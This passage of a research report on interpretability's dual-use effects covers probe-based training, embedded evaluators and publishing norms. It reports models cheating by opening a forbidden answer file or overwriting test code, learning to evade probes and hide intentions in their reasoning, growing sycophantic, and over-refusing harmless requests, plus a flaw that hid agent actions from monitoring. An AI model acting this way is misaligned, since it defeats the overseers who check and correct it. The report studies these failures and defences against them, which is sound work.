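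Comparing the hybrids gives a rough test of how much the H3 layer mattered. Fu and colleagues also built a hybrid from Gated State Spaces, the older design that had scored barely above chance on the induction head test. With two attention layers added, it reached a perplexity of 19.8, compared with 19.6 for the H3 hybrid and 20.6 for the Transformer. A hybrid without the H3 layer therefore achieved 0.8 points of the one-point improvement over the Transformer. Presumably the two attention layers could handle recall themselves, which left the H3 layers little to add.

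The result is very different without attention, where H3's perplexity of 21.0 was three points better than that of Gated State Spaces. The analysis of induction heads therefore seems to have helped the attention-free design, which companies didn't adopt, more than the hybrid form that they did. Perplexity on one dataset may miss other advantages, and each design was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But the comparison suggests that the well-known story overstates how much Anthropic's study contributed to the commercial hybrids.

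The same doubt applies to the work on attention sinks. In July 2023, two months before Xiao's team published, the programmer Evan Miller proposed in a blog post adding one to the denominator of the softmax function so that attention could attend to nothing. This is OpenAI's later formula with b fixed at 0. He was trying to get rid of outlier activations, which other researchers had already found troublesome. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s. The Qwen team's study of sinks helped explain why a gate worked, but the team could have found that it worked by trying it.

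When several people reach an idea within months of one another, each of them probably had little effect on when it appeared. Interpretability as a whole may still have made a difference, because Miller's proposal also drew on what people had seen inside trained models. If nobody had examined activations, developers would have had less reason to suspect a problem with the softmax function.

A commenter on the H3 post argues that if there are many ways to make a model more capable, developers will come across some of them anyway and another may not help much, but a single workable way to make a model safe could be very valuable if there are few. By that reasoning, people could trace many capability gains to interpretability even if its counterfactual effect was small.

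The published record could also understate the effect. Companies do not have to say where an idea came from, and they are least likely to describe their most valuable methods. Researchers also learn general facts, such as the importance of recall, and later use them without a citation. A search for papers that thank an interpretability team would miss these cases.

Measuring each project on its own would also miss this kind of gain. The commenter who asked for one decisive example proposed recording whether a piece of safety research raises general capability scores. By that measure, Anthropic's induction heads study would have shown almost no effect, because it didn't give the company a stronger model. The gain appeared nine months later, in a model built at another institution.

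Chan didn't treat the lack of successes as proof of safety. He wrote that because so few advances of any kind last, each case provides very little evidence, and a single one inspired by interpretability could still have a very large effect. Four cases over a dozen years are too few to estimate how often that might happen, but they show that studying existing models can lead to more capable ones, and that outsiders who study other people's models can prompt a developer to start that work.

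## Can interpretability tools be used directly to improve a model?

In the cases so far, researchers studied a model's internals and then thought of a better design. A developer can also use an interpretability tool's readings directly in training. Goodfire has tried this on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in its tests the trained models cheated less, gave in to users less and invented fewer facts. Critics worry that such training teaches models to hide whatever the tool reads.

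### How a probe becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. The score usually depends only on the result, so a model that cheats its way to the right answer earns as much as one that works it out. To change this, a developer can train a probe to recognise cheating from the model's activations, h. If the probe gives a score p(h) between 0 and 1, the reward becomes

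reward = task result − λ · p(h)

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the reward for solving a puzzle falls slightly with each extra attempt. A model that peeks at the answer succeeds the first time and gets a reward of 1, while an honest solution that takes four attempts gets 0.85, so training on the result alone favours peeking. Now suppose the probe's score, weighted by λ = 0.4, is subtracted from the reward, and the probe gives 0.9 to peeking and 0.1 to the honest solution. The reward is then 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 for peeking and 0.85 − 0.04 = 0.81 for the honest solution, so training favours honesty. But if the model finds a way of peeking that the probe scores at only 0.4, the reward for peeking rises to 0.84 and training favours it again.

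How easily that happens may depend on how the developer connects the probe to training. If training uses the probe's score only as a number, it makes heavily penalised answers less likely. Training can also calculate how each weight affects the score and adjust the weights to lower it. This gives a stronger signal, but it can lower the score by changing the activations while the answer stays the same. A more cautious option is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the output of the model being trained. Because the copy never changes, the model being trained can lower its score only by writing something different.

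### Goodfire's plan

Goodfire (2026) announced $150 million in new funding in February and described its purpose as using interpretability to "understand, learn from, and design models". Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explains the design aim in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model trained on sums written in pirate-speak gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. McGrath wants to split each training update into labelled features so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate-speak. Deleting the pirate direction fails because the model learns another way to represent it during training. He therefore looks for methods that don't "fight against gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts the weights.

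McGrath also expects models to learn more from each example, which is a gain in capabilities, so the plan is openly dual-use.

Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, dealt with invented facts in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Checking a factual claim takes an expert or a language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive to do for every attempt in reinforcement learning. Goodfire did the checking once, trained probes on the results, and then used the probes as the reward. The probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma, flagging doubtful claims and scoring the model's attempts to correct or withdraw them. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps with the search-based judge.

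False claims fell by 58%, but only about 10 percentage points of that came from the retrained model making fewer false claims by itself. Correcting and retracting individual claims accounted for another 12.5 points. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting these corrections and retractions into the text as the model wrote it, so that later sentences didn't build on an early mistake. Inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 25 points in the original Gemma, without any of the new training.

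### The forbidden file

On 5 November 2026, Goodfire published a broader set of experiments in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment on cheating, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). The prompt gave only a range that contained the target. A separate file held the exact number, and the model was told not to open it.

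At first the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts. After ten updates of ordinary training, it opened the file every time. With a penalty based on the model's internals, it almost stopped opening the file, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. A penalty based on a random direction had no such effect. Discarding every attempt in which the model opened the file worked in only one run out of three.

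The team then tested the same models on chess puzzles, with the best move stored in a forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess. The original model read the file in 30% of attempts and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number puzzles, those figures were 99% and 1%. The penalised models read the file in at most 0.4% of attempts and solved between 48% and 71% honestly.

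Honesty was unusually easy in the number puzzles because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model that noticed this could get full marks without opening the file. The models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly, so the method would work better on them, but no one has shown this.

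### Using a concept without relying on it

A probe penalty discourages a behaviour. Sometimes the problem is the reason for an answer, as when a program that screens job applicants takes their gender into account. Fel and colleagues handle this with a penalty on how much the model relies on a concept. In the version that worked best for language models, it is

penalty = λ · [(h · v) × (∇s(h) · v)]²

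Here v is the direction that represents the concept and s is the score the model uses to choose its answer. The product h · v measures how strongly the concept is present, and ∇s(h) · v measures how much the score would change if the concept were slightly stronger. The penalty is therefore zero if the model represents an applicant's gender but the score doesn't depend on it. The penalty is also zero if the model stops representing gender, in which case a probe can no longer detect it.

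The team used this penalty on OLMo 3, an open language model that becomes more sycophantic during a training stage in which it learns from pairs of answers. Most pairs contain a good answer from a large model and a poor one from a small model. An AI judge rated fewer than 1% of the answers as sycophantic, but the large model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo apparently learned from this difference. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. The penalty prevented the increase in sycophancy and kept nearly all the gains on standard benchmarks.

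In a medical test, the team trained an image model to recognise collapsed lungs from 1,152 X-rays. Every patient with the disease also had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it, so the model could succeed by finding the tube. On the kind of patient it handled worst, it was right only 33% of the time, compared with 56% after training on balanced data. An AI agent that wasn't told which X-rays showed drains then picked out features that looked irrelevant to the disease. Penalising the model for relying on those features worked as well as training on balanced data. Some versions did slightly better, but the test had only 25 patients of each kind, too few for a small lead to mean much.

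Reducing harmful answers had a clearer drawback. A reward computed on a frozen copy lowered Mistral-7B's harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.01 on a set of harmful requests, but the model also refused about a fifth of a set of harmless requests, up from 2%. After much longer training, its answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. People have also used knowledge of models' internals to weaken the safeguards of open-weight models.

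### Does the model learn to hide?

The main objection to using interpretability tools this way is that training a model against a probe may leave the model misbehaving as before while the probe no longer detects it. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports a similar result for written reasoning. When OpenAI penalised a model for thoughts about cheating, most of the cheating continued and the model stopped writing down its intentions. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning.

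The best evidence that a model can learn to evade a probe used in its training comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the function testing its code. They penalised cheating with a probe trained on other kinds of data and repeated the experiment ten times. Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first found forms of cheating that the probe had always missed. Once cheating was common, the model's activations also shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text, even though the probe's score entered training as a plain number. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that coding models trained against lie detectors often learned to hide deception unless the training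 included a further constraint.

A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for the model to exploit. A probe trained on examples of the exact loophole suppressed cheating. But when the team used it in runs that had not supplied those examples, the activations shifted as much as they had with the original probe.

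Goodfire's results are more encouraging, but they also show that training can damage a probe. In the number puzzles, the original probe could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones with 98% accuracy. When training adjusted the weights to lower the probe's score, its accuracy fell to 57%, little better than chance. With the other ways of applying the penalty, it stayed between 87% and 90%. In every case, a new probe trained on the finished model reached 97–98% accuracy. Fel and colleagues call such a shift "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation", which suggests an intention to conceal. In their account, training sends the information along a route that the penalty doesn't block.

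Information can also move into a form that an ordinary probe can't read. Suppose a concept x is either +1 or −1, and a model stores it multiplied by another feature c, which is +1 or −1 equally often. The stored number averages zero whatever x is, so comparing averages finds nothing. But a later layer can multiply by c again and recover x exactly. Fel and colleagues found a code of roughly this kind in a small artificial network when they removed the concept's direction and located it again every ten steps or fewer. Ordinary probes could read almost nothing, but a more flexible probe could still read the concept nearly perfectly, and the network kept using it.

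The difficulty of solving the tasks honestly probably helps explain why penalties mostly failed on programming and succeeded on number puzzles, though the models, probes and penalties also differed. When cheating took hold in the programming experiment, honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time. In Goodfire's puzzles, nearly every solution could be reached by a simple honest method. Wong and colleagues also found that including easier problems reduced cheating. If this explanation is right, penalties may work least well on the hardest tasks, which are the ones frontier developers most want their models to learn.

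### Should anyone do this research?

Many safety researchers would prefer to use interpretability only to audit models, not to train them. Neel Nanda disagrees in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and sees no obvious reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using internals. He also argues that training usually finds the easiest solution, so a penalty needn't be impossible to evade if an acceptable alternative is nearly as good. The number puzzles fit this argument well.

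Nanda thinks regularly retraining the probe would make a penalty more effective but would eventually produce a model that no probe could read. Goodfire's artificial network partly supports this concern. But in its tests on image models, Goodfire recalculated the concept's direction every 100 steps because the concept otherwise drifted away from the penalty.

A commenter on Nanda's post defends the usual rule. If developers train against bad behaviour, they can still look for it in the model's written reasoning and, beyond that, in its activations. If they train against the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level to check. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any method that seems to stop cheating, without first showing that their audits still work.

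McGrath proposes using one set of tools for training and a different set for testing. This would help if the two sets fail in different ways, but nobody has shown that they do for frontier models. The new probes that restored Goodfire's monitoring also needed labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect, and auditors would have no such examples for a kind of deception they haven't yet imagined.

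Nanda answered that nobody had yet shown interpretability to be reliable enough for audits, so there might be little to lose. That argument is harder to defend now that Anthropic uses interpretability to check models before release. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, Anthropic's tool for putting activations into words measured the model's suspicion that it was being tested at above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. Training that broke such a tool would do real harm. But refusing to study the question would leave developers to learn the answer on their most powerful models, so small experiments like Goodfire's seem worth doing, even if no company should yet copy them at scale.

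### Repairing one model, or improving them all

Some of these techniques fix a fault in a particular model. OpenAI deliberately trained a version of GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance, and the model then suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traces such behaviour to features for a "misaligned persona", and reports that further training on correct information pushed the model back towards good behaviour. These features are specific to that model's weights, so a competitor with a different model would gain little from a list of them and would have to find its own.

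A method for finding such features and using them in training is different, because any developer with access to its next model's weights and some labelled examples can apply it to that model. Goodfire has published its method and code. It developed the method on models that other organisations had trained, so this is an example of the fourth arrangement described earlier, further training of someone else's model. A group that could never afford to train a frontier model can evidently invent a training method that a frontier developer might use.

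Whether developers will use interpretability tools this way is less certain. Nanda thought a company would do so only for a major gain, because adding the use of model internals to its highly tuned training software would be a nuisance. A commenter replied that the changes would take a few days. If the commenter is right, a modest gain would be enough.

### Is a more reliable model a safer one?

A model that solves problems instead of cheating is safer and more useful. Nanda counts preventing this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as both a safety and a capability gain. The sycophancy result is mainly a safety gain, since the model became less sycophantic but didn't score higher on benchmarks than it would have with ordinary training.

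The chess results give some evidence for the opposite. Before training, the model solved 26% of the puzzles honestly and peeked in 30%. If every peek had become an honest solution, the total would have been 56%, but the best penalised model reached 71%. Practice on the number puzzles presumably also taught it something else, such as how to work through a task with tools. The penalty matters to capability here because ordinary training taught the model to rely on the file, and its honest solutions fell to 1%.

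The largest capability gain may come from cheaper supervision. Reinforcement learning, the most productive method in AI development, has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The hallucination project suggests that a developer could pay for expert checking once, train a probe on it, and then use the probe to reward a model thousands of times at almost no cost. If this works for other subjects that are hard to check, such as medical advice, developers could use reinforcement learning in those subjects too. That would be valuable to every developer, including those with no interest in safety.

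Using interpretability tools directly to improve a model doesn't always work. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, describes a probe that recognised correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters. When the students added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

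Nanda also guesses that using internals purely to improve capabilities, for example to write tidier code, would damage audits less than using them to make a model safe. Training against a probe for cheating could disturb the signals that auditors need, whereas a probe for untidy code has little to do with deception. If so, safety applications need the most careful testing.

### Learning from a model

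Interpretability can also help people learn from a model. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In 2023, DeepMind researchers searched its activations for concepts that human players lacked. They looked for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and kept the concepts that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves in similar positions more often. Four players are too few to measure the effect, but the result shows that people can learn at least some of a superhuman program's knowledge.

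McGrath took part in that research, and Goodfire now pursues the same idea in science. It worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features that matched known biology, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. Nobody had labelled these for the model, so the features are evidence that it had learned real biology, but biologists learned nothing new from them. In January 2026 Goodfire claimed to have identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

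Extraction of this kind doesn't make the model more capable, and an analysis-only group can do it. The risk depends on the subject. A new chess idea harms nobody, but a new fact about biology could help people cause disease as well as cure it. Extraction is therefore the branch of interpretability closest to dual-use research in the older, biological sense, where the danger lies in the knowledge itself.

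## How does knowledge spread to partners and the public?

Interpretability findings spread beyond the group that made them through at least four channels: publication, work under privileged access, investment and commercial partnerships, and staff who change jobs. A publication can reach everyone but contains only what the researchers chose to write down, while a researcher who changes jobs can bring everything they remember to one new employer.

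### Four channels

The best-documented spillover happened through publication, when the Stanford-led group that designed H3 drew on Anthropic's study of induction heads. The two groups needed no contract, and Anthropic could not control how anyone used its results.

With privileged access, by contrast, the developer learns of findings first and in the most detail. In March 2026 METR sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that the employee found. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring no longer covered it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The project dealt with monitoring rather than a model's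 internals, but an interpretability analyst working on similar terms would pass on findings in much the same way.

The third channel is money, such as the stake Anthropic bought in Goodfire in 2025. The stake gives the two companies a reason to talk, and Anthropic profits if Goodfire's methods succeed, but it doesn't necessarily give Anthropic access to unpublished results. Goodfire also works directly with organisations that train models, such as the Arc Institute and, since November 2026, OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

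Goodfire, which Anthropic partly owns, now helps debug the models of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. A contract can forbid Goodfire from passing OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic, but it can't easily stop Goodfire's staff from getting better at debugging large training runs and using that skill for their next client.

Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers, and this channel is the hardest to observe. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they believed OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. They presumably took much of their knowledge of training large models with them. In interpretability, McGrath worked on the AlphaZero study at DeepMind before he joined Goodfire. A researcher who makes such a move also remembers what papers tend to leave out, such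 as which approaches failed.

### What analysts learn from developers

Analysts who work with a developer may also learn its confidential methods. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of how a company develops its models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers improve an agent. Evaluators who work on site may pick up both by accident, when they overhear conversations or when employees tell them things over lunch that the employees would never put in a document.

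AI companies worry that evaluators on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could seat evaluators away from unrelated work, lend them company laptops, log what they open, and check their notes before they leave the building. They also suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must similarly wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than one of the company's own engineers, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

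Evaluators can carry knowledge between companies without changing jobs. METR, for example, has examined models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who learns a training method at one company will still know it when they visit the next. Assigning a separate team to each client would help, but few organisations have enough qualified people to do that.

Theft is a further risk because an evaluator may hold several developers' secrets at once. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

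### What privileged access can include

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides access into five types. The first two columns of the table follow this scheme. The third is an estimate of what each type could reveal about the developer's own methods.

| Type of access | What the analyst can do | What it could reveal about the developer's methods |
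|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and see the probabilities behind each token | Little more than customers can find out |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, on example answers, with a custom objective or by reinforcement learning | How the model responds to training |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations and gradients (the adjustments that training would make) | Much of the model's design |
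| Modifying | Change weights or activations, for instance to switch off a component | Which components matter for which abilities |
| Further information | Examine training data, copies saved during training, and related models of different sizes | How the developer built the model |

Interpretability research usually requires inspecting a model, modifying it or both, so it needs more access than most other kinds of safety research. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers, 25 of them on interpretability. Of those 25, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open models, and two combined several kinds of access. None relied solely on an API, through which a customer's software sends prompts to a closed model, but five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did.

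Company researchers had a large advantage in access to models. They used their employer's own models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics had such access in one of 18. Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers, and seven of them, all academics, said limited access influenced which projects they pursued. One said that the lab had "settled on other projects".

A developer can let an outside analyst run experiments on a model's internals without revealing them. For example, the analyst could supply labelled sentences, and the developer could train a probe on the resulting activations and return only the probe's accuracy. Bucknall and Trager point out that an analyst can also switch off a component and observe the effect on the output without knowing the component's internal values. With this kind of access, an outsider could search for a direction that represents deception while learning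 almost nothing that would help a rival copy the model.

This approach is limited when an experiment gives a strange result, because an analyst who sees only an accuracy score has trouble finding out why it is low. Interpretability researchers also told Bucknall and Trager that knowing a model's design was important for their work. Even so, the core features that Bucknall and Trager recommended for a research service in 2023 included token probabilities, fine-tuning and stable versions of each model, but not activations.

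Progress after that was slow. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators still often had limited access, information and time.

### Embedded evaluators

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), which the research organisation GovAI helped produce, argues for this arrangement.

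A developer that gives a remote analyst access to activations or weights has to expose them, or the credentials for them, over the internet. If the analyst works in the developer's offices, the developer can use its own machines and a locked room. Charnock and colleagues therefore think that on-site work can combine deeper access with tighter security, although on-site evaluators will also come across more secrets by chance.

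Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as the developer's risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that publication by the developer can't replace this access because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

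Anthropic and OpenAI both made commitments that month. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have desks, company laptops, ongoing access and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

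Anthropic carried out its promise within about a month. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives more of the terms. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto a publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

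Evaluators get different terms depending on which of three tiers they are in. METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

The exception for architecture is the most important term for dual-use risk because it withholds some of the details a competitor would most like to copy. It probably hinders METR fairly little, since METR can judge many risks from a model's behaviour and the company's records. The same exception would hinder an interpretability team much more. To explain how a model stores a fact, or why an attention head gives little weight to an instruction, the team needs to know how the developer connected the model's parts.

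METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing its review of the misalignment section in October and its review of the automated research section in November. It had also reviewed Anthropic's earlier reports, so the two reviews alone don't show how much the new access added.

OpenAI had tested a more restrictive arrangement before it made its promise. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose where it had done so.

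There was a good reason for this unequal sharing. The researchers had found an exploit that could hide hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor, and publishing it in full might have helped someone use it. But readers of the summary could not tell whether material had been removed to protect users or to protect OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

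The agreements OpenAI signed in November are less restrictive. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is essential that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He takes this as a sign of retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

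These evaluators could learn a great deal about how OpenAI trains its models. Apollo Research says an ideal assessment of a training run can cover intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the tasks themselves, the reward signals and the datasets. Together, these account for much of the difference between developers' training methods. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's view that training data of this kind is sensitive mainly in bulk, so evaluators could examine a sample. That seems right for a dataset, whose value depends on its size, but less reassuring for a clever reward, which an expert might understand after seeing a few examples.

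### The publishing dispute of 2023

Researchers who publish their work have less control over who uses it than evaluators under contract do. In 2023, interpretability researchers debated how much of their work to make public, with H3 as a recent example of what publishing could lead to.

Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan argued that no single publishing rule fits every project. They said the decision to publish depends mainly on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. They proposed differential publishing, in which researchers publish work widely if it is unlikely to advance capabilities much, and otherwise show it first to a few trusted people and organisations.

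They also warned against taking reassurance from a record of harmless releases. A few publishing decisions probably account for most of the impact, so a group that has released five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of releasing a major one. They were not very reassured by the field's small effect on capabilities so far, either. They suspected that interpretability was still too far behind the best models to be of much use for anything, and that its value to developers would grow along with its value for safety.

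Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants more secrecy. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he supports a network across several organisations whose members share findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He accepts that this would slow research, and that too much secrecy too early would stop the field from growing. He also thinks people who want more secrecy should worry first about the capabilities research that companies do openly.

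Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the field needed to plan for success. He thought that to align an advanced model and detect deception in it, people might have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performed about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who understood models that well could probably also build far better ones. Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up secure ways of working together before they needed them, including vetting and confidentiality agreements, or at least honour-bound promises of secrecy. A commenter on Soares's post also suggested central lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, and saw no way to avoid the resulting loss of efficiency.

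Neel Nanda argued for openness. He wanted a large, thriving field that included academics, some of whom would inevitably be excited about capabilities, and he considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. In his view, researchers should think twice about a result that would directly help someone build a stronger model without helping anyone understand models better. But he thought it was too hard and too paralysing to trace every indirect effect of a basic insight. He thought newcomers in particular worried far too much, since an unsupervised first project is unlikely to advance capabilities by accident.

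Nanda thought that choosing the right project mattered more than deciding who should see the results. Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, held a similar but stronger view that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Secret work can still leak or inspire others to copy it. If someone has to do risky work, Casper wanted it to be people who wouldn't profit from the result. He also observed that many interpretability methods make models less capable, which he saw as an extra reason to publish them.

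Casper's advice works well when a safer project would teach researchers nearly as much. He and Bushnaq disagree mainly about whether such a project exists. If the insight needed to detect deception would also let people build much better models, researchers can't avoid advancing capabilities without giving up the ability to detect deception. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly suspect that research more valuable for safety also tends to be more valuable for capabilities. If so, following Casper's advice would exclude some of the research most needed for safety.

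Differential publishing has a different weakness. It relies on predicting a result's effect, which Hobbhahn and Chan admit is often hard. A reviewer might well have seen little capabilities potential in either the induction heads study or the first research on attention sinks.

Soares's network would be difficult to run across several organisations. One participant in the debate praised Anthropic's early circuits research but thought publishing it had been harmful, and wanted researchers to keep more results within a local cluster. When asked how that would work across organisations, the participant had no better answer than to keep results within a single group, and suggested invitation-only workshops for recruiting people.

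Some of what Bushnaq wanted now exists in the contracts for embedded evaluators, which require vetting, confidentiality agreements and company-controlled devices. The contracts are meant to protect the developer's secrets from outsiders, and they don't limit what the developer does with the outsiders' findings. Soares wanted to keep insights away from people who would use them to build stronger models, but embedded evaluators report to those people.

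### What secrecy costs

Researchers who keep a result secret lose other people's criticism, which matters in interpretability because impressive results often turn out to mean less than they seemed to. Google DeepMind's team publicly reported that its sparse autoencoders had been less useful than it expected. If it had kept quiet, other groups might have spent another year on the same approach.

Secrecy also slows the development of tools. A commenter on Soares's post argues that people underestimate this slowdown because they think of interpretability as a search for one big insight. The commenter compares interpretability tools with cars and PyTorch (a machine learning software library), both of which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. Better interpretability tools would probably help capabilities too. The commenter would still prefer a world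 where, after five years, capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could easily look inside their models.

The strength of that argument depends on what is being shared. Software for recording activations improves as more people use it, but a single fact about how attention works doesn't. A group could therefore share its software and withhold a few sensitive results, though outsiders might soon use the software to find the same results.

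Limited sharing most obviously disadvantages developers who never see the work. If a small group discovers a reliable sign of deception and tells only one company, every other company's models remain as hard to check as before. The companies outside a trusted network may also be the least careful, whose users would benefit most from the finding.

### Apollo Research's policy

Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, turned differential publishing into a written policy soon after the dispute. Hobbhahn and one other person drafted it.

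Apollo Research's original policy has three levels. Apollo can share a Public project with anyone. All employees and selected outsiders can see a Private project. Only named individuals, inside or outside the organisation, can see a Secret one. Every new project starts as Secret, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify doing so. The director normally decides, after consulting the people who proposed the project. Apollo says it prefers to widen the audience in small steps because publication is nearly impossible to reverse.

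The policy also covers knowledge that Apollo gains from developers. Apollo could hide the source of a model from its own staff, so that an engineer would see only the name "model 1". For work on a model's internals, it offered to use a guarded room without outside network access at the developer's offices. It could also give the developer its tests to run, or let the developer's staff operate the parts of its tools that handle the most valuable information. This last option would pass Apollo's methods to the developer, the reverse of the usual flow.

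Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the current version. Apollo still starts every new project at the highest level of privacy and puts the burden of proof on sharing, but the statement no longer names the three levels or the person who decides. It adds that Apollo accepts no payment that depends on the outcome of its work, and no investments or miscellaneous grants from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This rule wouldn't quite cover Goodfire, because its investor is Anthropic and it analyses OpenAI's training runs.

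Apollo's stated reason for secrecy also became less specific. The original policy described a risk that Apollo might gain fundamental insights into how AI works that would speed up AI progress without a proportional gain in safety. The 2025 version refers only to "some risks" if certain parties got access to Apollo's research. That version describes only some of Apollo's norms, so Apollo may still hold the older concern internally.

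Apollo's policy shows that a research group can keep a differential publishing policy for years while working with leading developers. It is harder to tell whether the policy has prevented any harm, because neither version gives the number of projects Apollo has kept secret, and no one can observe what others would have done with the withheld results.

### One finding at four levels of sharing

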